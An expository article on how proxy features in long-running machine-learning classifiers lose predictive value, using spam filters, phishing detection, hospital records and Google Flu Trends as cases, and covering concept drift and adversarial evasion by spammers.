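# How Predictive Features Become Obsolete in Long-Running Machine-Learning Classifiers

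## What a proxy feature is and when it counts as obsolete

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, or programs into harmful and harmless ones. Most modern classifiers get their sorting rule through machine learning. Developers collect past items that someone has already classified, and an algorithm works out which properties go with which class. The finished classifier may then run for years, while the senders, programs and habits behind the old examples change. A property that was once more common in spam can become equally common in legitimate mail, or even more common there. If the classifier still counts that property as evidence of spam, the property is an obsolete feature.

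### From a message to a verdict

A spam filter takes a message as input. A feature is anything about the message that the filter can measure, such as whether it contains the word "click". A label is the correct answer for that message, either spam or legitimate. Spam is the target class, which is the class the filter has to detect.

*A Plan for Spam* (Paul Graham, 2002) describes a spam filter simple enough to follow by hand. Graham took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. Training consisted only of counting how often each word, header fragment and piece of web code occurred in each set, then using those counts to compute the probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message, the filter picked the fifteen words whose probabilities were farthest from 0.5 and combined those probabilities into a single score between 0 and 1. It treated the message as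 spam if the score was above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages.

The cut-off of 0.9 is the threshold, and the developer chooses it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine-learning course, has the example of two messages with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. Two figures show how well a given choice works:

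- recall = spam caught / all spam
- precision = spam caught / all messages flagged

Raising the threshold tends to improve precision and lower recall, as Google notes in the same course. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when one class is rare. If 1% of mail is spam, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

### Why training rewards proxies

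A proxy feature, or cue, is a measurable property of the input that predicts the target class without being what makes an item belong to it. Every feature measured by a spam filter that reads only a message's text is a proxy. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources for mail providers to block, defines spam as unsolicited bulk e-mail, meaning that the recipient has not given verifiable permission and the message is one of a large batch with substantively identical content. It calls spam "an issue about consent, not content", and the text of a message does not show whether the recipient agreed to receive it.

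A useful cue can look absurd. In Graham's program, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. Red letters do not make a message unsolicited, but they predicted spam because spammers in 2002 happened to use them often.

Training cannot distinguish a cue of this sort from a defining property, because the algorithm only adjusts the classifier until it makes few errors on the examples, using any feature that helps. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the task determines which answers are right but not how the model should reach them. An incidental feature can even be the better predictor in the training data if the relevant features are noisier. How easily a feature is learned also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity from its availability,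 meaning how readily a model picks it up, and cites experiments in which neural networks preferred features with a simple linear relation to the label over features that needed a more complicated transformation. A network may therefore rely on a cue more than the cue's predictive power warrants, even when training has just ended.

Like old spam filters, deep-learning models can rely on proxy features. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists shortcuts that researchers have found in these models, including image textures, backgrounds, infrequent words and, in medical data, clinical heuristics. A test set from the same source as the training set will not expose these shortcuts because it contains the same coincidental correlations.

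A proxy feature can be predictive only in the setting where its data was collected. UCI's *Spambase*, a public dataset from 1999, holds 57 features of 4,601 e-mails. Its legitimate messages came from the creators' own work and personal mail, so the word "george" (one creator is George Forman) and the telephone area code 650 indicate that a message is not spam. Both are good evidence for a filter on that mailbox but worth little or nothing elsewhere. The features also include the frequency of "1999", which was likely to become less useful after that year.

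A proxy feature differs from a proxy label, which is a stand-in for the outcome. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give the examples of a model that predicts the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need, and one that predicts re-arrest in place of recidivism. Better features will not fix a proxy label, because the model still learns to predict the substitute. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) cites research showing that a model can do well on the proxy label and still be inaccurate on the true one if the gap between the two is not random. A spam filter can have problems with both its features and its labels. Graham proposed giving each user a delete-as-spam button and training the filter on whatever the user deleted with it. Those deletions record that an email annoyed the user, which is close to, but not the same as,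 the user not having consented to receive it.

### Likelihood ratio and evidence weight

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature should affect the classification. It is the feature's frequency in the target class divided by its frequency in the other class. In Graham's mail, the word "click" occurred in 79.7% of spam and 1.2% of legitimate messages, a ratio of about 66.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the evidence weight. The name is old. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces "weight of evidence" to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and recounts how Alan Turing arrived at the same quantity independently while breaking codes in 1940 and 1941. Its attraction is that weights add up. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is spam after one has seen a feature equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio, and in logarithms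 the multiplication becomes addition:

log odds after = log odds before + evidence weight

A classifier can add the weights of several features if the features occur independently of each other within each class. Graham's spam filter treats words as independent in this way. If a message contains two words that indicate spam with probabilities of 97% and 99%, and there is no other evidence, the combined probability of spam is 99.97%.

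A feature's weight applies to the feature as the developer has defined it. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a later version of the filter that counted words in the subject line separately from words in the body. "Free" then had a spam probability of 98% in the subject line and 65% in the body. The earlier filter counted both together and gave the word a probability of 76%.

This example follows a hypothetical word through three periods. When the filter is trained, the word occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. The filter is then frozen, meaning nobody updates its weights. The probabilities assume equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, and all logarithms are natural.

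| Period | In spam | In legitimate mail | Likelihood ratio | Evidence weight | True chance that a message with the word is spam | Frozen filter's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 1% | 20 | 3.00 | 95% | 95% |
| Later | 2% | 1% | 2 | 0.69 | 67% | 95% |
| Later still | 1% | 4% | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% | 95% |

When a message contains the word, the filter overstates the odds of spam by a factor of 10 in the second period and 80 in the third. The value in the last column is the same in every period.

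Reliance is how much the classifier uses a feature, and validity is how well the feature predicts the class now. In a word-counting filter, reliance is the stored weight, which stays at 3.00 while validity falls from 3.00 to −1.39. Reliance is harder to measure in a neural network because no single stored number holds it. A feature is obsolete when its current evidence weight is near zero or has changed sign, but the classifier still uses the old weight. The word is clearly obsolete in the third period and borderline in the second, when its current weight is 0.69. Turing measured such weights in decibans, and Good estimated that the smallest change human intuition can notice is about one deciban or half of one. A weight of 0.69 is three decibans, so the word is still evidence in the second period, but far weaker evidence than its stored weight indicates.

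### What an obsolete cue costs

The damage depends on which of the two frequencies has moved. If a cue disappears from the target class, recall falls. Suppose the rest of a message puts the chance of spam at 40%, and the filter uses Graham's threshold of 90%. If the message contains the word, the stored weight raises the score to 93% and the filter flags it. At the time of training, the word thus helps the filter catch spam it would otherwise miss. Once spammers drop the word, the same spam scores 40% and reaches the inbox.

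A classifier loses precision when a cue spreads to the other class. In the third period, the word has spread to legitimate mail. The filter still scores a message containing it at 93%, although a weight fitted to current mail would give 14%. The message is probably legitimate, but the filter sends it to the spam folder.

Out of 10,000 spam and 10,000 legitimate messages in each period, a filter that used only this word would flag 2,000 spam and 100 legitimate messages in the first period, 200 spam and 100 legitimate in the second, and 100 spam and 400 legitimate in the third. Precision also falls in the second period, from 95% to 67%, but only because the word catches less spam while the number of false alarms stays at 100. In a filter with plenty of other working cues, that effect would be slight, and the main loss would be the 1,800 spam messages that this word no longer catches.

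A cue can lose its predictive power because spammers stop using it or because ordinary mail starts to match it. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes a flood of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon abated, and few of the terms peculiar to it kept much predictive power. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up points for each rule a message matches, had a rule that matched any date in 2010 or later. Such dates were suspicious while 2010 was still in the future, and automatic scoring had given the rule 3.5 points. On 1 January 2010, ordinary mail began to match. jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), an account by one of the filter's developers, says the rule effectively lowered the default spam threshold from 5.0 points to 1.5 and gives a false-positive rate of 2% over the next 13 hours.

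Graham's 2002 list of spam words includes "unsubscribe", and that cue has probably moved in the same direction, but more slowly. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to its accounts to make unsubscribing easy. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google asks these senders to include a one-click unsubscribe header in all their marketing mail. Legitimate newsletters therefore have good reason to include a cue that once suggested spam. Spammers can add the header too, so finding out how far the likelihood ratio has moved would require counting the cue in current spam and legitimate mail.

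### Covariate shift, concept shift and concept drift

Researchers on changing data write x for the input and y for the class. P(x) describes how often inputs of each kind occur, P(y) how common each class is, and P(y|x) the probability of the class given the input. Bayes' rule, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) takes as its starting point, connects them:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

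The term P(x|y) is the frequency of an input within a class, and it supplies the two numbers in a likelihood ratio.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector whose training pictures all show sunny days. Pictures taken in rain or snow differ from the training pictures, but what counts as a car has not changed. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now has a different probability of belonging to the class. Concept drift covers both kinds of shift. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, define it as any change over time in the joint distribution P(x, y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a change in P(y|x) alone, and uses "label shift" for a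 change in P(y) that leaves P(x|y) the same.

These definitions do not line up neatly with obsolescence, for two reasons.

Usually x stands for the whole input, and a cue is only a part of it. Barboza and colleagues repeat a well-known example of a classifier that learned to recognise cows partly by the green pasture around them, and that may fail when shown a cow on a beach. If more cows appear on beaches, the probability that a given picture shows a cow, judged from the entire picture, stays the same, but green pasture becomes weaker evidence of a cow. This covariate shift in whole pictures is therefore a change in P(y|x) when x is only the pasture cue.

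The probability that a message containing a given word is spam also depends on the mix of classes. Fawcett reports data from one mailbox in which the share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. If a word had a steady likelihood ratio of 20, a message containing it would have about a 90% probability of being spam at the low end of that range and over 99% at the high end. This change in P(y|x) strictly meets the definition of concept shift, even though the word is exactly as good a cue as before. The evidence weight doesn't depend on the class mix, so it is a better measure of a single feature than P(y|x).

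The size of a shift is also not a reliable measure of its harm. Webb and colleagues measure drift by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the invented word, the distance within each class, averaged over the two classes, is 0.09 between the first and second periods and only 0.02 between the second and third, even though the cue's meaning reverses in the second, smaller step.

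### Rare features

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, use the term "feature decay" for the way old features in security data become irrelevant to the task. Whether a feature is obsolete depends on how its frequencies in the two classes compare, so a feature can become rare without becoming obsolete. Counting how often a feature occurs requires no new labels, but the count alone can't show that the feature has decayed. If the invented word had fallen to 0.2% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate mail, its likelihood ratio would still be 20 and its weight still 3.00. The filter would seldom use the word, but it would still be strong evidence of spam when it appeared. Graham made the point about "madam", which was uncommon in spam but never occurred in his legitimate mail: "it's all about the ratio". Some cues are also rare for only part of the year. Fawcett found that "christmas" surged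 in spam late in 2002 and expected it to return each year.

Conversely, a word that occurs in 30% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail is common but gives no evidence about whether a message is spam.

Rarity does affect how accurately the weight can be measured. In 10,000 messages of each class, a word that appears in 0.2% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate mail would turn up about 20 times in spam and once in legitimate mail. One more legitimate message containing the word would cut the estimated ratio from 20 to 10. Graham's program ignored words that had appeared only a few times.

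## How features lose their meaning when nobody is trying to defeat them

SpamAssassin's rule against dates in 2010 or later failed because 2010 arrived, not because of anything spammers did. Other cues have failed because a word had several uses, a hospital replaced its software, a search engine changed its suggestions, or a technology that once marked respectable websites spread to nearly all websites. Most measurements of these failures date from before 2025. They are still good evidence of how cues fail, but they come from older classifiers, and current models might be affected more or less.

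### A word with several meanings

People often post about a landslide on social media two or three days before the news reports it. *Concept Drift Adaptive Physical Event Detection for Social Media Streams* (Suprem, Musaev and Pu, 2019) describes a landslide detector that uses such posts. It collected posts containing words such as "landslide", "mudslide" or "rockslide", then used classifiers to decide which ones were about a real landslide. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Weak Supervision on Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Suprem, 2019) estimates that about 94% of posts were still irrelevant after keyword filtering. The keywords can also refer to an election victory, the Fleetwood Mac song "Landslide" or, as *EventMapper* (Suprem and Pu, 2020) notes, an ice cream called Mississippi Mudslide.

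Every post that reached the classifiers contained one of the keywords, so the presence of a keyword could not distinguish posts about real landslides from other posts. The classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words, which depend on what else people are calling a landslide at the time. In the United States, election posts appear in large numbers each October and November. A classifier tuned to reject them suits those months, but Suprem and colleagues warn that it may miss real landslides the rest of the year.

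The team trained classifiers on posts from 2014 and tested two versions on posts from the second half of 2018. One version stayed frozen, while the other received new training data every month. By December 2018 the frozen version had an F-score of 0.762 and the updated one 0.988. (The F-score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) The gap in landslides found was wider. The paper reports shares of 28% for the frozen version and 71% for the updated one, and describes this as an increase of 350%. These numbers agree if the 71% counts only the landslides that the frozen version missed, which would mean the updated version found about three and a half times as many. A program labeled the posts by matching them to the places and times of known landslides, so some labels are probably wrong, and the sample for August 2018 had only 212 posts. In *EventMapper*, Suprem and Pu also found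 that classifiers trained on 2014 data performed worse on posts from each of 2017, 2018 and 2019.

During an election, posts about politics make up more of the stream and posts about real landslides make up less, so both P(x) and P(y) change. The word "landslide" alone also becomes less likely to refer to a disaster, even though a post about a blocked mountain road is as likely as before to be about a real landslide. Suprem also reports a change in P(y|x) for whole posts: some posts that counted as irrelevant in 2014 were indistinguishable from relevant posts in 2018. "Indistinguishable" here means close together in an embedding, a numerical representation that places similar texts near each other. This closeness is weaker evidence of a change in P(y|x) than the same sentence with two different correct labels would be. The papers also do not identify the words whose weights changed, so they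 show that the classifiers aged but not which cues were responsible.

The election posts are predictable from the calendar, but other changes are harder to predict. Suprem and Pu distinguish between the slow spread of new vocabulary, the sudden arrival of a viral meme, and "flash" drift, which briefly gives a word a new meaning.

### A new record system in a hospital

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center replaced its intensive-care records software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different numerical codes for the same measurements. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied how this affected classifiers that use a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die there. Their data covered 21,877 stays between 2001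 and 2012, with 181 laboratory results and vital signs.

A classifier trained on the old codes receives no heart rate under code 211 for a patient admitted in 2009. The researchers gave most of their models two extra inputs for each measurement: whether staff had taken it in a given hour, and how long ago they had last done so. Before 2008, a missing measurement could help predict the outcome, since staff order tests according to a patient's needs. Under the new system, code 211 was missing for patients who died and patients who survived alike, so its absence had a likelihood ratio of 1 and an evidence weight of zero. A classifier trained on the old records would still use the old weight. This explanation follows from how the researchers set up the data, although they did not measure the weights of individual codes.

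They compared four ways of presenting the measurements to a classifier:

- raw codes, with each of the 181 codes as a separate feature
- principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses the features into a smaller number of combinations, here 68
- automatic grouping, in which software matched the codes' written descriptions to concepts in a medical vocabulary
- clinical grouping, in which experts sorted the codes by hand into 68 categories, so that 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate"

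The table compares the raw codes with the clinical groups by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers retrained each model every year on all earlier data. The drop is the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year, 2003. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks that process measurements in time order.

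| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, clinical groups | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Clinical grouping held up best, though the LSTM still lost 0.13. Principal component analysis did worse than the raw codes. Automatic grouping helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover.

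The models that used raw codes did not recover quickly, even with yearly retraining. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of data from the new system. One likely reason is that most of the training records still used the old codes.

The switch abruptly changed P(x), the distribution of the inputs, at the level of codes, and it also changed what a missing code meant. A change of software does not alter P(y), the share of patients who die, or the relation between a patient's heart rate and the risk of death. Merging the old and new codes works because it restores a feature whose relation to the outcome never changed.

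The hospital could have foreseen all of this, because it would have known the date of the switch and could have matched the codes in advance. Researchers using the public records usually couldn't see the year, because the curators had shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. Most studies therefore mixed old and new records in both training and testing. Nestor and colleagues got special permission to see the years. Their random forest on raw codes scored 0.82 when they mixed the years in the usual way, but averaged 0.76 when it had to predict later years from earlier ones.

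### Searches that followed winter

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. It produced a quantity instead of a class, but it depended on cues in the same way as a classifier. Its developers looked for search terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Those figures usually arrive about two weeks late.

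Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, explain why this was risky. The developers searched among 50 million terms for those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. Others, such as searches about high-school basketball, matched because they and flu are both common in winter. The developers removed such terms by hand, but Lazer and colleagues judge that the first version was still "part flu detector, part winter detector". The system completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Flu had become common (a change in P(y)) without the winter searches that normally accompanied it.

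Google's engineers updated the model that year, and it later began to overestimate flu instead. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. From August 2011 it was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. A model that combined the two sources and corrected for recent errors did better than either, at 0.232. The searches therefore still contained information about flu, but the system was using outdated weights to convert them into estimates.

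The cause of the later errors is disputed. The most common explanation was that alarming news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but doubt that it explains more than two years of overestimates. They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". These changes might have led each sick person to make more flu-related searches. As evidence, the researchers found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the system's errors.

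That evidence is a correlation, and outsiders could not test it on the original model because Google never published the 45 search terms it used. Suprem and Pu's later summary also lists several causes, including the failure to add new CDC data. Lazer and colleagues wrote in *Twitter* (2014), a reply to critics, that the problems were not inherent to the field, so they were not arguing against this kind of data in general.

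If changes to the search engine were responsible, search volumes rose without a matching rise in flu, which shifted P(x) and meant that a given volume implied less flu than before. Each change was sudden, but Google made 86 in June and July 2012 alone, so their combined effect could have looked gradual. Google was best placed to foresee this because its own staff were changing the searches the flu model used. Nobody could have predicted when the pandemic would come, but the developers had already seen evidence in the basketball searches that some of their cues were following the season.

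### Encryption becomes normal

Phishing sites imitate trusted organisations to steal personal data. HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, was once most common on sites that sold goods or had password-protected accounts, so a phishing classifier could treat it as a sign of legitimacy.

The security company PhishLabs has counted how many phishing sites use HTTPS, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, has published many of the counts. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2018) put the share at almost a quarter in the third quarter of 2017, up from less than 3% a year earlier. APWG reported 35% for the second quarter of 2018. PhishLabs' *More than half of phishing sites use HTTPS* gives 46% for the end of that year and 58% for early 2019, and its *Abuse of HTTPS on nearly three fourths of all phishing sites* gives 74% for the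 end of 2019. The share kept rising until the last quarter of 2020. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) put it at about 83% in that quarter and the next, and APWG reported 82% for the second quarter of 2021.

Free certificates helped HTTPS spread among both legitimate and phishing sites. A website needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and the most basic kind verifies only the domain name, not the person or company behind it. Let's Encrypt issues these basic certificates free through an automated system. Browsers also began to warn visitors about sites without HTTPS, which gave honest site owners another reason to adopt it. By late 2017, desktop Chrome users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS. Phishers could use the same free service. APWG describes one who bought the domain onlinecheckdevice.live on 31 January 2018 and immediately used it for an imitation of PayPal, with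 a certificate from Let's Encrypt. In early 2021, 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites were of the basic kind.

If half of legitimate sites used HTTPS in both 2016 and 2017, then with phishing as the target class, the likelihood ratio of HTTPS rose from about 0.06 to 0.5 in a year, and its evidence weight rose from −2.8 to −0.7. These are rough estimates, because the one-half is based on the Chrome figure, which counts page loads rather than sites. In the third quarter of 2020, PhishLabs found that phishing sites had become more likely than websites in general to use HTTPS. On that comparison, the weight had reached zero or become slightly positive, making HTTPS at most weak evidence of phishing.

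HTTPS stopped being a reliable sign of legitimacy because phishing sites began using it too. If only honest sites had adopted it, it would have become a stronger sign. Some phishing pages got HTTPS without any effort by the phisher, since a page on a hacked website can use the site's existing certificate. Other phishers chose encryption to reassure their victims. This was deliberate imitation, but it was meant to deceive people and not necessarily to defeat a classifier.

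P(x) thus changed over several years as encryption spread, and P(y|x) changed as phishing sites became a larger share of the sites with HTTPS. The counts do not show whether P(y), the share of all sites that are phishing, also changed. By early 2018, APWG already expected phishers' use of HTTPS to keep rising as free certificates became more available, according to Global Security Mag's *APWG research indicates that 25% of phishing sites are now abusing HTTPS*. The pace varied by country, and in early 2021 only 56% of phishing sites in a Brazilian sample used HTTPS.

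Newer work gives no reason to treat HTTPS as a sign of honesty again. SecurityBrief UK reports that 95% of phishing was in encrypted traffic, based on data that the security company Zscaler collected between October 2025 and March 2026. This figure comes from a vendor and measures traffic, so it is not a direct continuation of PhishLabs' series. *Characterizing the Trust Dilemma* (Lindkvist, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared the encryption quality of 500 phishing domains, all chosen because they used HTTPS, with that of popular domains and other malicious ones. The phishing domains made the most use of recommended encryption methods and of TLS 1.3, a recent version of the protocol behind HTTPS. Up-to-date encryption is therefore no more reliable than encryption alone as a sign that a site is honest.

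Researchers are still looking for useful cues in the certificates themselves, as Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) do for Danish domains. But Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026) found that on free hosting platforms, where the provider manages the certificates, many apparent signs of phishing reflected the hosting provider. A classifier that learned those signs could fail if phishers moved to another host or the provider changed its practices.

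### Old cues in published feature lists

Published lists of features can keep a cue in use after its value as evidence has changed. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (Hannousse and Yahiouche, 2020) collected 87 commonly used features from four earlier reviews. They include the use of HTTPS, although the paper's introduction cites a figure of 78% for the share of phishing sites that use it. A list compiled this way favours features that many researchers have used, whether or not they still work. *Detecting Phishing sites Without Visiting them* (Pagadala, 2022) had a feature that marked a site as legitimate if it used HTTPS with a certificate that was at least a year old and came from a trusted issuer.

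Including an old cue is not necessarily a mistake. Pagadala notes that HTTPS alone does not establish legitimacy, and a classifier trained on current examples can learn to give a useless feature almost no weight. The danger is greater when developers take the examples or the weights from the same period as the feature list. Hannousse and Yahiouche ask researchers to date their datasets so that others can test features on data from different periods.

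Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024), in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?*, tested whether what a classifier learns from one phishing dataset carries over to another. They used two public datasets, one with 88,647 web addresses and one with 19,431, that had 20 features in common, such as the length of the domain name and the number of dots in the address. A classifier using only these features was 92% accurate when trained and tested on the first dataset and 93% on the second. When it was trained on the first and tested on the second, accuracy fell to 51%. In the opposite direction, accuracy was 59%, lower than a program would have achieved by calling every address legitimate, since about 65% of the test addresses were.

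Some features had opposite meanings in the two datasets. Short domain names counted as evidence of phishing in the first dataset, and long ones did in the second. Whether Google had indexed an address also reversed its meaning, although this may only be because the datasets coded "yes" and "no" differently.

Training on a mixture of both datasets brought accuracy back to 91% on the first and 92% on the second. The 20 features were therefore still usable, but the weights learned from one dataset were wrong for the other. A feature can need a different weight even when its name and definition stay the same. Because the datasets came from different sources, the experiment does not isolate the effect of age. It also did not include HTTPS among the 20 features.

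## How opponents wear out a feature

Phishers may have adopted HTTPS only to reassure their victims, but spammers also change their messages to get past filters. Fawcett says spam changes over time because different products and scams come into fashion and because spammers are in an arms race with filters. Early spam had predictable subject lines, such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which were easy to check for.

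In an arms race, the filter's own weights influence which features change. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that standard methods for handling concept drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

### When a change is worth its cost

Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering as a game. A developer trains a filter on mail that nobody has tampered with, and a spammer then studies the filter. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam that gets through and loses some amount for each feature changed. For each message the filter would catch, the spammer finds the edits that would get it through with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

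The main drawback of changing a message to evade a classifier is often that the message becomes less useful. Deleting the link to a shop takes a second, but a message without the link may sell nothing. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) used this reasoning to set the penalty a spammer incurs for changing each feature of a review on Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They made the penalty for removing web addresses or phone numbers ten times that for adding words or capital letters, relative to how much each feature normally varies. They call the exact values rather arbitrary.

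Their formula for the decision applies to any classifier. A classifier f gives +1 to inputs it accepts and −1 to inputs it rejects, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing an input from x to y. The sender's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Getting a rejected input accepted raises f by 2. If the classifier rejects x, the sender switches to the accepted y with the lowest c(x, y), provided that value is below 2, and otherwise leaves x alone. A sender whose input is already accepted has no reason to change it. The 2 comes only from using +1 and −1 as the two outcomes, so c has to be on the same scale.

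The same reasoning applies to people who break no rules. Hardt and colleagues cite research showing that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school began to admit students on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books would then be a weaker predictor of how well a child would do.

A spam message is still spam after the spammer deletes a word from it. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer changes only P(x|y) for spam, while legitimate mail and the proportions of the two classes stay the same. When spammers drop a cue, the numerator of its likelihood ratio falls and the denominator does not change. With SpamAssassin's rule about the year 2010, by contrast, legitimate mail changed.

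Evasion also causes concept shift, even when x stands for the whole message. Edited spam resembles the kind of message that used to be legitimate, so messages of that kind become more likely to be spam.

### Why a cheap, heavily weighted cue goes first

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a filter adds up evidence weights and flags any message with a spam probability above 90%, or log odds of 2.2. A spam message contains three cues with a total weight of 5.0, which gives it a spam probability of 99%. Getting the message through is worth 20 units to the spammer.

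| Cue | Evidence weight | Cost of removing it | Weight removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sales word | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Link to the shop | 1.5 | 15 | 0.1 |

Deleting the sales word costs 1 and lowers the score to 88%, so the message gets through. Removing the exclamation marks and the link instead would cost 16 and leave the score at 95%, so the spammer deletes only the word. If the word were the product's name and cost 25 to remove, the spammer would send the message unchanged and the filter would keep catching it.

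Spammers had reason to make this edit because the filter relied heavily on the word. If nine in ten of the spammers who used the word make the edit, its likelihood ratio falls to a tenth of what it was, while its stored weight in a frozen filter remains 3.0.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their model on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate messages from a mailing list about linguistics. Their naive Bayes filter, like Graham's, treated words as independent. It missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. The simulated spammer could then add up to 20 words to each message, all equally easy to add, and began with those the filter treated as the strongest evidence of legitimate mail. With these words added, the filter missed all 481 spam messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

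A version of the filter built to account for these edits missed 93 and 164 respectively. But the experiment assumed that the spammer knew every weight in the filter and that the filter was given the spammer's costs.

The researchers also had the spammer and the filter take repeated turns in the game where the spammer adds words. The filter's performance never stabilized. Once the spammer had added a set of innocent words to many messages, those words became common in spam, and retraining removed their value as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then stopped using them, so they became good evidence again, and the spammer went back to them in the next round. An obsolete feature can therefore become predictive again if opponents stop exploiting it.

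A filter is harder to evade when it spreads its reliance over more features. In spam experiments in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), the opponent had to change more words to evade classifiers with more even weights. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) calculated the best attack on a filter with 20 features, which cut its accuracy from 98.4% to 66.1%. They then alternated at random between two filters that each used 10 of those features. This pair was 96.2% accurate on unaltered mail and 86.8% accurate under attack.

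The best defence is difficult to calculate. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change depends only on separate scores for the starting point and the end point, such as how useful a message is before and after editing. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best classifier closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard in general to find a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small adjustment would improve once senders have responded to it.

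### Reaction and selection

Spammers rarely know a filter's exact weights. Hardt and colleagues note that this information can leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from what the classifier accepts. A cue can also disappear from spam even when no sender knows anything about the filter.

A feature can wear out through deliberate reaction, where senders change their messages because of the filter, or through selection, where senders whose messages happen to lack the cue stay in business while others drop out. To see how selection works, suppose 100 spam campaigns are running and 20 of them use a word that the filter blocks. Each month, half of the campaigns that use the word give up for lack of customers, while the rest continue without changing their messages. The share of campaigns that use the word falls from 20% to 11% after one month, and to less than 2% after four.

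Selection and deliberate reaction both lower the word's likelihood ratio, but selection can only favour variants that already exist. If every campaign used the word, selection could not act until someone left it out by chance. A sender who reacts deliberately can drop the word at any time or invent a replacement. To tell the processes apart, researchers would have to follow individual senders, because reaction changes a given sender's messages, while selection changes only the mix of senders.

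Spammers can also select deliberately, by sending several versions of a message and keeping the ones that work. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), published by Barracuda, which sells e-mail security, reports that attackers appear to do this with AI-generated wording. It compares the practice to marketers testing two versions of an advertisement.

Counting cues only in delivered spam would be misleading about either process. Even if senders changed nothing, a cue word would become rare there as soon as the filter started working, because the filter removes the messages that contain it.

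### Thirty months of spam

Colbaugh and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation in about 128,000 e-mails from 1999 to 2006. The e-mails came from public sources and a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. They condensed the frequencies of more than 250,000 words into 20 features, each a weighted combination of many words, then calculated each feature's quarterly average separately for spam and legitimate mail.

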